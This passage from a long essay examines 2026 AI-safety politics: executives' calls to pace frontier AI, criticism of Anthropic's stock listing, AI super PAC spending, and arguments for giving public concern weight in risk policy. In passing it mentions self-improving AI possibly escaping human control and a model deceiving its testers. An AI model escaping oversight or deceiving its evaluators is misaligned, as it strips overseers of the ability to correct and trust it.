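Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed the call, and Altman promised evaluators similar access to OpenAI. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which applied the capture argument to a whole country by accusing the plan's backers of using "regulatory monopolies" to hold back China.

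The executives asked for less than Coxon did. He wanted a pause, while Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting model training. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over similar concerns, advised Coxon before Coxon resigned. He suspected that the executives' talk would "dissipate and redirect" the political will that had built up, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). If he is right, the companies gained by replacing a demand for a pause with a plan they could accept.

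### Anthropic's listing and its critics

Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November, ten weeks after Coxon's resignation, becoming the first of the leading independent model developers to do so. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, a record. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, which rose to about $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day. The Korea Times reports that Amodei and his six co-founders together own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price.

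The day before, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement that Amodei signed, published a statement against his company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. At least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Anthropic did not immediately respond to the newspaper.

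The signatories included prominent safety advocates such as Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute. Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development, also signed. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, attributes this unusual alliance partly to wording vague enough for almost anyone to accept. The signatories agree that Anthropic should not be trusted with power but disagree about who should hold it.

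Two of the accusations concern specific events. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a promise to pause development on its own if adequate safeguards were not in place. Before the listing, Anthropic also told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, which it called a potential competitive advantage. Amodei had publicly described much the same process as a danger. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the potential advantage gave the company a reason to continue with something its chief executive said companies should pursue very carefully, if at all.

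The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. If so, the company behaved as most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees would have expected. A year earlier, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of nearly the opposite, a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). A company could do both by supporting a law that burdens its rivals while lobbying to remove the clauses that would burden itself. To show that Anthropic did both, critics would need to compare its requests with drafts of the bills, clause by clause.

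Anthropic's critics have faced the same suspicion. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* argues that organisations behind the statement, including MIRI, want power for themselves, and cites MIRI's draft international agreement. The criticism applies to that draft, but Verdon and other signatories who favour rapid progress have little reason to want such an agreement.

### The self-interest reading

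People who attribute the September warnings to self-interest describe several gains. One is promotion, which critics had already alleged in 2023. The political scientist Ian Bremmer adds in GZERO Media that slower development would suit companies that were struggling to finance and build enough data centres. He accepts that the risks are real but thinks industry leaders exaggerate them, some deliberately and others without realising.

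AI companies may also gain higher valuations. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that large AI companies can present themselves as the safest investment and so draw money and computing power away from smaller competitors, an advantage he called a "moat". This would not require a new law, because investors and chip suppliers would be the ones shutting out smaller companies.

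There is little stock market evidence that the warnings raised Anthropic's price. Its revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, which would have attracted investors whatever its executives said about extinction. In the week of Coxon's resignation, The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* cited a projected valuation of $2 trillion, a third more than the valuation implied by the offer price in November. So the company did not sell for more than people had expected when the warnings began. This doesn't show that the warnings lowered the price either, because investors had by then become nervous about AI companies in general.

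The third possible gain is favourable rules. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the government's AI testing centre, told Associated Press that the companies were offering to set their own auditing terms and choose their own evaluators, not asking for more oversight by that centre. This is a fair criticism of Amodei's first step, under which a company could decide whom to let in, but it is less fair to his position as a whole, since he had asked for a federal agency that could block unsafe models during the dispute over a testing body.

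### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, considers all of these stories clearly false and gives three reasons.

He begins with experts who have no company to promote. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. About 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full-time, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 50%. LeCun, who is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

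These researchers share the companies' fear but don't necessarily support their remedies. The survey results that Alexander cites cover the size of the danger and the need for research, but not pacing, embedded evaluators or joint agreements between companies. Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner, and others with no AI company to promote signed the statement against Anthropic. The people who resigned gave up shares that the executives kept, so their resignations are better evidence of their own sincerity than of their former employers'.

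Alexander's next reason is that company leaders were worried about AI before they had AI companies. He cites Altman and Amodei, whose early statements are on record, and Musk, who called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had any business in the field. In a 2017 interview, while an OpenAI employee, Amodei also said he hoped competing organisations could be brought to cooperate on safety. That makes it hard to dismiss the plan he published nine years later as an idea invented for the stock market listing.

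The same record suggests how honest fear and self-interest can combine. In 2015 Altman wrote that, ideally, regulation "would slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He may have been sincere, but people who hold this view usually count themselves among the good guys, so they would expect to benefit from such regulation.

Finally, Alexander argues that such a plot would be incredibly stupid. Events after Coxon's resignation support him. Senator Bernie Sanders used Coxon's warning to promote a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Subscribers sued the companies over the proposed slowdown, and Trump rejected it. An executive who wanted light rules and a calm market would be unlikely to have planned this. But companies may misjudge how people will react, or expect the harshest bills to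 fail and a milder one to pass. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. That is an expensive way to get publicity, though a short pause might cost little compared with what a successful share sale would raise.

### How sincere people gain

Even a sincere warning can help the company that issues it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of the people Anthropic recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes respond in a similar way. He welcomes this because it pushes other companies to copy the practice, a process he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic still benefits from its reputation for safety, even if the race works exactly as he hopes.

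Amodei also argues that Anthropic can improve the industry's behaviour more effectively if it leads, although he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. For anyone who believes this, commercial success is part of the safety plan. The belief may be correct, but it makes self-deception easy, because nearly anything that helps the company can count as helping humanity. Marks's explanation of why developers carry on also combines commercial incentives with distrust of rivals.

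The timing of the call to slow down fits both readings. Amodei says that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later systems. At the time, Anthropic trailed OpenAI and Google. By September 2026 the models were far more capable, and Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may regard this as a practical way to persuade companies to take part. It also means that the leading company could accept his plan and keep its lead.

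Anthropic's position has sometimes hurt the company. Amodei says it has given up revenue and parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. In November, the company was still in a legal battle with the White House, which had demanded that it remove some restrictions on military use of its models. Both make a purely cynical explanation of its position less likely.

In November Amodei suggested that legislation should require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, and should set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A speed limit would restrict the process that Anthropic advertised to investors as an advantage. If it applied equally to every company, it could also stop a challenger from using that process to overtake. Whether such a law favoured Anthropic would depend on where legislators set the limit and whether companies that were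 behind could keep catching up while complying with it.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies' political spending is a useful check on their public statements because it reflects what they want. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures cited by Wei and colleagues. By 2025 the most visible money was going to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

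The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and wants a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. By its own account, it raised $125 million in the second half of that year. HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) lists its biggest donors as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife. On the other side, Anthropic backs Public First, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, opposes candidates the industry supports.

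Sledge (2026) tracked the spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) gives his main figures. The two big networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. Of that, $21.3 million was spent for or against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI bill and was running for Congress. He lost in June. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, puts Leading the Future's share of the primary spending at $27.4 million, including $8 million against Bores. If the two counts are comparable, Public First spent about $23 million, not much less than Leading the Future.

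These donations complicate the idea that the industry uses fear to get regulation. Anthropic fits it best, since it warns of catastrophe and funds candidates who want stricter rules. Andreessen Horowitz dismisses the warnings and funds the other side. OpenAI's leaders were divided or inconsistent, with Altman calling for slower development while the company's president, Brockman, was a main donor to the network fighting state regulation. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation in September, the month of the warnings, but gives no reason.

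The spending had mixed results. Super PACs aligned with AI and cryptocurrency companies spent $127 million across more than 100 primaries and won about 90% of them, according to Politico figures in The New Republic. That success rate exaggerates their influence, because Leading the Future put most of its money behind candidates who were already likely to win. It spent little on close races in the general election, and most of its riskier choices lost. In South Carolina, two committees spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost. Public First also backed several losing Republicans, though it did better with Democrats. Public First, an interested party, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

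Campaign money can also influence legislators without deciding an election. Sacha Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, believes Leading the Future wanted to frighten members of Congress away from AI safety altogether. Election results don't measure that effect, because a legislator who drops a bill to avoid hostile advertising may still win easily. Bores thought the attacks on him had drawn more attention to AI.

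## Why public concern has a claim on policy

Companies and campaigners compete for officials' attention, but most of the people an AI disaster would harm belong to neither group. Three arguments support giving their concern some weight in policy: people exposed to a risk should have a say in it, how much risk to accept is a question of values, and people without formal qualifications sometimes know things experts miss.

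### A say for the people exposed

A company that releases a dangerous AI model risks other people's lives as well as its own money. AISIG's blog post *Why the Struggle for Safe AI Must Be Political* applies the "all-affected principle", which it credits to the democratic theorist Robert Dahl, to such decisions. Under this principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to take part in making it. Technology companies and governments make the decisions about AI, but the risks fall on society as a whole.

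The principle is most convincing where people can't avoid the risk. A mountaineer chooses to climb, but someone who never uses AI could still die in an epidemic that a terrorist engineered with its help. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) cites researchers who argue that nobody may build superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent.

Exposure to a risk is a good reason to give people a say in decisions about it, but a poor reason to give them a veto. Taken literally, the principle that a decision needs the consent of everyone it affects would let any one person block almost anything, because almost every decision affects somebody. It would also prevent American or Chinese voters from authorising a powerful AI system on behalf of everyone else, because the system would affect people in every country.

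Giving the public a say in AI policy would have precedent in other technical fields. Laird (1993) described public participation as already the norm in decisions on where to build nuclear power plants, what levels of toxic chemicals to allow in the air and what to do with hazardous waste.

### Two people and a 5% chance of disaster

Suppose engineers estimate that a proposed chemical plant has a 5% chance of a disaster that would make the neighbouring town uninhabitable. Without a disaster, the plant would bring $100 million in benefits. Anna and Ben both accept these estimates. Anna values the loss of the town at $1 billion, roughly the cost of rehousing everyone. Ben values it at $3 billion, because he thinks a community is worth far more than its buildings.

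If *p* is the chance of disaster, *B* the benefit without one and *L* the loss with one, the expected gain is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*. In millions of dollars:

- Anna: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = +45
- Ben: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 3,000 = −55

Anna would build the plant and Ben would not. At a 5% risk, the expected gain is positive only if the loss is less than 19 times the benefit. Anna thinks the loss is 10 times the benefit and Ben thinks it is 30 times, and no further study of the plant's valves will show who is right. Engineers could still end this particular disagreement by cutting the risk to 1%. The limit would then rise to 99 times, and both would expect a gain.

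Ben might still object that the profits go to investors in a distant city while the town bears the risk. A surgeon may perform an operation with a 5% risk of death on a patient who agrees to it, but not on a competent patient who refuses, however good the odds. Anna could answer that governments build airports without asking every neighbour, and that the elected council's vote and fair compensation are enough.

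| Input | Technical? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | Mostly | Engineers can estimate it once somebody has decided what counts as a disaster |
| Physical damage and number of people harmed | Yes | Evidence and modelling can improve the estimate |
| Income and jobs from the plant | Mostly | Economists can estimate them, but not whose gains matter most |
| How bad the loss is compared with the benefit | No | It depends on what people care about |
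| Whether the division of risk and benefit is fair | No | Studies can describe the division but not justify it |
| Whose consent the project needs | No | It is a moral and political question |

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause serious harm. Even if they agreed, people would still be divided over how much risk to accept. A patient with an illness that AI research might cure could reasonably accept a higher risk than a healthy twenty-year-old.

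*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that safety is a vague term, and that making AI safe for everyone it affects requires continuing participation by citizens. It illustrates this with a dispute between the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Amazon about face recognition. In 2018 the ACLU used Amazon's software to compare photographs of members of Congress with arrest photographs, and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, and that police should use a much higher one. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones. Engineers can measure both error rates, but they can't use them to work out how many innocent people the police should be allowed to stop to find one suspect.

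The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, extended this argument to AI safety as a whole in *Science* in 2023. As Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, they opposed a narrowly technical approach and wanted researchers to study AI's risks within the social systems that use it. They argued that no group of experts should decide alone which risks count or which values a safe system should follow, and wanted public debate on whether to build "god-like" AI at all. Because their argument concerns who chooses the goals, it applies to both extinction and present harms, whichever danger is greater.

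### What the sheep farmers knew

Public concern can also correct experts' factual errors. The best-known case comes from Cumbria, in north-west England, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) draws on long interviews with hill farmers there.

Thunderstorms brought radioactive caesium down on the British uplands in May 1986. Scientists and politicians dismissed the effects as negligible, but on 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in some areas. It expected the ban to last three weeks. Nisbet (2026) explains the reasoning in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*. Officials had found lamb containing 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, against a limit of 1,000. Lambs excrete about half of their caesium every 12 days, so such a lamb would fall below the limit in about a week.

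The calculation assumed that the lambs would not take in any more caesium. Scientists had studied lowland clay soils, which trap caesium so that plants can't absorb it. Upland soils are mostly acidic and peaty, so the caesium kept passing into the grass and back into the sheep. The government extended the ban indefinitely. The restrictions at first covered about 9,000 farms and a fifth of the country's sheep, and the last of them ended in June 2012, 26 years after the ban began.

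The farmers knew things about sheep that the scientists did not. When officials advised them to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, the farmers knew there was so little of it that the flock would strip it within days. Scientists also spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on fenced plots to see whether it reduced contamination. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the trial. The scientists ignored the warning and later quietly dropped the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

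The farmers were less reliable about the source of the caesium. Many blamed Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site where the authorities had kept a 1957 reactor fire largely secret. Scientists insisted that the mixture of isotopes clearly showed it came from Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. So some of the farmers had been wrong to rule out Chernobyl, and the scientists had been too confident.

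Local knowledge could not establish how dangerous the meat was, either. Nisbet reports that a later official assessment estimated that, without any restrictions, the more exposed consumers would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts a year. The usual limit for members of the public is 1 millisievert a year.

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, draw a narrower lesson from the case than many of Wynne's readers do. They see the farmers as specialists without certificates rather than lay people, and such specialists form small groups within the population. Sheep farmers can therefore improve a decision about sheep, but a London commuter has nothing to add about the behaviour of caesium. This is a sound limit on the argument from knowledge, but it does not affect the arguments from exposure and values, because the commuter eats lamb and has a stake in how much radiation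 the government allows in it.

For AI, the closest equivalents of the farmers are people who live or work with the systems, such as warehouse staff and content moderators. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that the expertise needed to reduce harm often lies outside the companies that develop the models. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a 2023 meeting of AI safety and AI ethics researchers that Lazar helped to organise. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, observed afterwards that much safety work leaves out community advocacy groups.

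Nobody has long experience of living with a superintelligence, so knowledge from experience bears less directly on the risk of extinction. It could still help with the human part of the problem. The Edinburgh Futures Institute compares this to designing a laboratory for dangerous pathogens, which requires knowing what mistakes people make when tired and distracted. Nurses and machine operators may know as much about such mistakes as AI researchers do.

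### Dread, control and fairness

Experts often complain that the public fears the wrong things. In *Perception of Risk*, published in *Science* in 1987, the psychologist Paul Slovic examined why public and expert judgments of risk differ. He compared how several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, while a panel of risk experts ranked it twentieth. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League members ranked them twenty-second.

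The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths per year. Lay people could estimate those deaths fairly well when Slovic and his colleagues asked them to, but they did not judge risk by deaths alone. They judged a danger riskier if it inspired dread, if the people exposed could not control it, if it could kill many people at once, if the benefits went to somebody else, or if it was new and poorly understood.

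Suppose one technology kills 100 people every year, all of whom chose to use it. Another usually kills nobody but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people who had no choice. The expected number of deaths is 100 a year in both cases. A person can accept this arithmetic and still consider the second technology worse, because they care about whether the victims had a choice and about the loss of whole communities, which the average leaves out.

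Fiorino (1989) defends lay judgments of risk on similar grounds. Residents may worry more about a hazardous waste site than about radon, a radioactive gas, in their own homes, even though the radon is more dangerous. Fiorino thinks they are using different criteria from experts, including how much a decision may disrupt a community, rather than being irrational.

In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff (2003) wants governments to deal systematically with what experts don't know and can't control. Her "technologies" are methods and habits of thought that focus on framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning. Before approving an AI system that decides who receives welfare benefits, for example, officials could ask what problem it is supposed to solve, which claimants an error would hurt most, who would save or lose money, and how anyone would find out that it had failed. A forecast of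 the error rate would answer few of these questions. Jasanoff does not expect agreement to follow automatically. Her article *The Dilemma of Environmental Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, challenges the comforting idea that science and public participation easily complement each other.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks defenders of the public's risk judgments mistake many plain errors for values. In both *The Laws of Fear* (2002), his review of Slovic's collected papers, and his book *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that people overestimate dangers they can easily call to mind and neglect probability when they are frightened. In one experiment he discusses, people would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

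Such errors can cause deaths. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 350 more people died on the roads in the following three months as a result. Precautions also carry risks. A government that delays AI to prevent a disaster might also delay a medicine. Sunstein therefore wants officials to use cost-benefit analysis, which can reveal consequences that frightened people overlook.

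Sunstein is right that a government shouldn't base a law on a false belief because the belief is popular. One way to separate errors from values is to give people accurate figures and see whether they change their minds. Somebody who opposes the second technology in the example because they think it kills 10,000 people a year may stop when they learn the true average. If they know the average and still object, calling them irrational doesn't answer their objection. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, and many experts would say the worst risks from AI fit that description.

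### Cascades and campaigns

People who know little about a danger often rely on what others seem to believe. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein explain how this can turn a weak fear into a national demand for action. A vivid event gets people talking. Some listeners take the talk as evidence that the danger is serious, while others keep their doubts to themselves because they don't want to seem heartless. Each new expression of alarm makes the danger easier to remember, so it seems more likely. Eventually politicians act, although the evidence may be no better than when the talk began.

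If three neighbours warn you about a chemical after reading the same article, you still have only one source. Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State next to an old chemical dump. They argue that the scare there in the late 1970s led to an expensive national clean-up law, although studies had not established serious harm to the residents' health. They also describe "availability entrepreneurs", activists who deliberately start or feed a cascade.

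The theory fits AI well. Few people can test a claim about superintelligence themselves, a resignation letter can reach millions overnight, and films have given people vivid images of hostile machines. A legislature that responded to the resulting alarm within days could easily pass a bad law.

Cascades can also produce false reassurance. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, set out to explain why risks that experts consider minor often cause strong public concern, but their theory also allows social processes to weaken concern. Experts may follow one another too. The researchers who agreed with Cremer and Kemp only in private kept quiet for much the same reason as a neighbour who says nothing about Love Canal. Handing the decision to a small professional community therefore doesn't remove the problem. Kuran and Sunstein propose more scientific review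 and cost-benefit analysis, which would slow the move from alarm to law while leaving the public's values in place.

A related worry is that AI campaigners manufacture public concern and then cite it as a mandate. Some evidence suggests that public anger also has sources outside the safety movement. PauseAI, a campaign group, condemned all violence after an attack by a man who had reportedly posted in its public chat. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that safety insiders condemned the attack while some ordinary opponents of AI celebrated it. Even if the movement created this anger, it did not control it. But one incident can't establish how much of the wider concern began with campaigns.

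Public concern that began with a campaign may still be justified. Health campaigners deliberately made people worry about smoking, and smoking does cause cancer. A campaign weakens the public's claim on policy when its organizers rely on false statements, hide who paid for it or invent supporters. People can detect some of this without technical training. Collins and Evans point out that anyone can ask whether a speaker has been unreliable before, whether the claims are consistent and whether they are suspiciously self-serving. People can ask the same questions about industry campaigns meant to reassure them.

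### Rule by the informed

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that most voters know too little to use political power responsibly. He thinks citizens have a right not to live under laws chosen by ignorant voters, much as a defendant has a right not to go to prison on the verdict of jurors who ignored the evidence. He suggests that *epistocracy*, or rule by the informed, might do better than democracy. A country could give extra votes to people who pass a test, or let a knowledgeable council veto bad laws.

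According to this argument, the interests of the people exposed to a risk are a reason not to give them control over it. If AI could kill everyone, people have more reason than ever to want competent people in charge. Almost nobody would prefer an ignorant decision just because they had helped make it.

Estlund's point that knowing better does not give anyone authority over others applies here too. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he adds that an educated electorate might share hidden biases whose harm outweighs the benefit of its knowledge. This is a practical concern in AI because few members of Saeri and colleagues' expert panel came from outside North America and Europe. According to Rost's summary, Dahl similarly objected to any class of guardians because they would need virtue as well as knowledge, and in practice have shown too little of either.

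Brennan has since proposed a scheme that tries to correct for such biases. Everyone votes, takes a short test of political knowledge and gives details such as age, sex and income. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had passed the test. The scheme accounts for the whole population, but someone has to choose the test questions. In a vote on AI, a test on instrumental convergence would classify different people as informed than a test on employment law. Field's survey suggests that this could change the result, since safety researchers and people in industry disagreed about whether others exaggerate the risks.

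Rost notes that Brennan's argument, taken to its logical extreme, leads to rule by a superintelligent AI. If superior knowledge were enough to justify rule, people would have to obey an AI that knew more than any human. Rost finds that such a ruler would fail important tests of legitimate government, because citizens could not follow its reasoning or effectively challenge its decisions. Anyone who would refuse to obey it on those grounds accepts that authority depends on something besides knowledge.

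Democracies can still use experts to make decisions. Legislatures let central banks set interest rates, and this works because legislatures can monitor the banks, judge their performance and take the power back. An expert AI regulator could be legitimate under the same conditions. Brennan's argument is a good reason to create one and to inform voters better, but not to make it permanent or put it beyond voters' control.

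### Decisions, inquiries and rights

The public's judgement on questions of value should be binding if people have had a chance to hear the evidence and an institution answerable to them turns that judgement into law. In the plant example, the engineers report the 5% and the elected council decides whether to accept it. For AI, these questions include how much risk of catastrophe a company may impose on others, how much delay to accept for more safety and who should pay for any harm. A company understands its own model better than the public does, but that doesn't give it the right to overrule the public on these questions.

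Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, would give the public more power over riskier uses of AI. They propose public comments and hearings for low-risk uses, citizen panels and workshops for medium-risk ones, and binding decisions by affected groups, including vetoes, for high-risk ones. It makes sense to give people more say when they have more to lose. But a high-risk decision may depend on a technical fact, such as whether a test can detect sabotage, and a veto would let one group block a safety measure that everyone else wanted. Sahoo and Chhawacharia admit that it is unclear how to choose a community's legitimate representatives.

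On questions of fact, public concern should prompt an inquiry and a published answer. The Cumbrian farmers asked for measurements of caesium on the high fells from before the Chernobyl accident, which would have helped test their suspicion about Sellafield. The ministry never produced any, and Nisbet confirms that nobody had taken them. Officials should have admitted that the measurements were missing, even if they disagreed with the farmers. Relations improved when farmers helped monitor the sheep and discussed the results, and when local scientists spoke openly about uncertainty. Likewise, if many people fear that an AI model deceives its testers, a government should commission an independent test before it bans the model or tells them not to worry.

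Rights limit what even a well-informed majority may do. In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein warns that a frightened majority may too readily accept restrictions that fall on other people. He wants courts to insist that the legislature, and not the executive alone, authorises restrictions on liberty, and to scrutinise closely those that burden an identifiable minority. An audit of every large AI developer would survive that scrutiny more easily than a ban on researchers from one country. MIRI's proposed monitoring of individual researchers would need particularly strong safeguards, including a way to appeal.

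People have the same rights whether or not the majority is afraid. Most voters might accept police use of face recognition at an 80% threshold, but they can't give up an innocent person's protection against wrongful arrest.

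## What risk warnings do to public opinion

Critics of extinction warnings think they distort what people worry about, which would make public concern a poorer guide to policy. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature*'s editors described "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk as unconstructive and called for serious discussion of actual risks. This complaint is usually called the *distraction claim*, which holds that people who hear about extinction pay less attention to discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs. The claim could be true of ordinary people, or of the governments and foundations that choose what to work on.

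### Three experiments on distraction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract individuals from AI's immediate harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans on 1 February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced for gender and ideology.

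Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential risk. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they judged only whether AI would cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this "capability" question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. In May they asked instead about the likelihood of each outcome within ten years and, separately, its impact if it happened. In June they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

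If the distraction claim is right, people who read about existential risk should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table gives the effect of the headlines about existential risk in points on the rating scale. Because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, they adjusted the P values for the number of tests. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

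| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability for existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability for immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
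| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. In February they also raised concern about immediate harms rather than distracting people from them. The only result that supports the critics came in May, when people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance. It did not recur in June, when the estimate was +0.11 with an unadjusted P value of 0.45. That implies a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a true effect as large as May's would be surprising. However, the two experiments differed in that half the May participants were British, and each May participant rated one statement per category while the June participants rated all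 of them.

In June, participants generally thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of both about equally.

Hoes had no obvious wish to defend the warnings. On social media, she summarised the result as people putting current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to that phrase but notes that any bias she had would have worked against the finding.

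The experiments show that reading five headlines about extinction does not promptly make people care less about bias or lost jobs, but they can't show what years of coverage do. By 2024 the control group had probably heard the warnings of 2023 too, so the experiments compared people who had met the idea before with people who had just been reminded of it. Rating scales also let people mark every danger as serious, whereas someone with one free evening for campaigning has to pick a cause. In the earlier experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the risks and say whether they would support a petition, but they base their conclusion on the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

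### Where governments and foundations put their attention

A survey respondent can worry about two problems at once more easily than a ministry with ten AI specialists can work on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts the Zurich experiments as evidence against the claim that risk warnings distract individuals, but leaves open what happens to official agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that when powerful bodies set the agenda for governing AI, already documented harms, such as damage to the economy or the environment, can be overlooked.

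Events in 2023 give their worry some support. *Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk came up in the White House, at 10 Downing Street and in the European Parliament. Britain then held its AI Safety Summit in November.

At the summit, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophic dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to addressing current harms.

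Other decisions from the same months count against the claim. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November, ten American foundations announced that they would spend more than $200 million to address AI's current harms.

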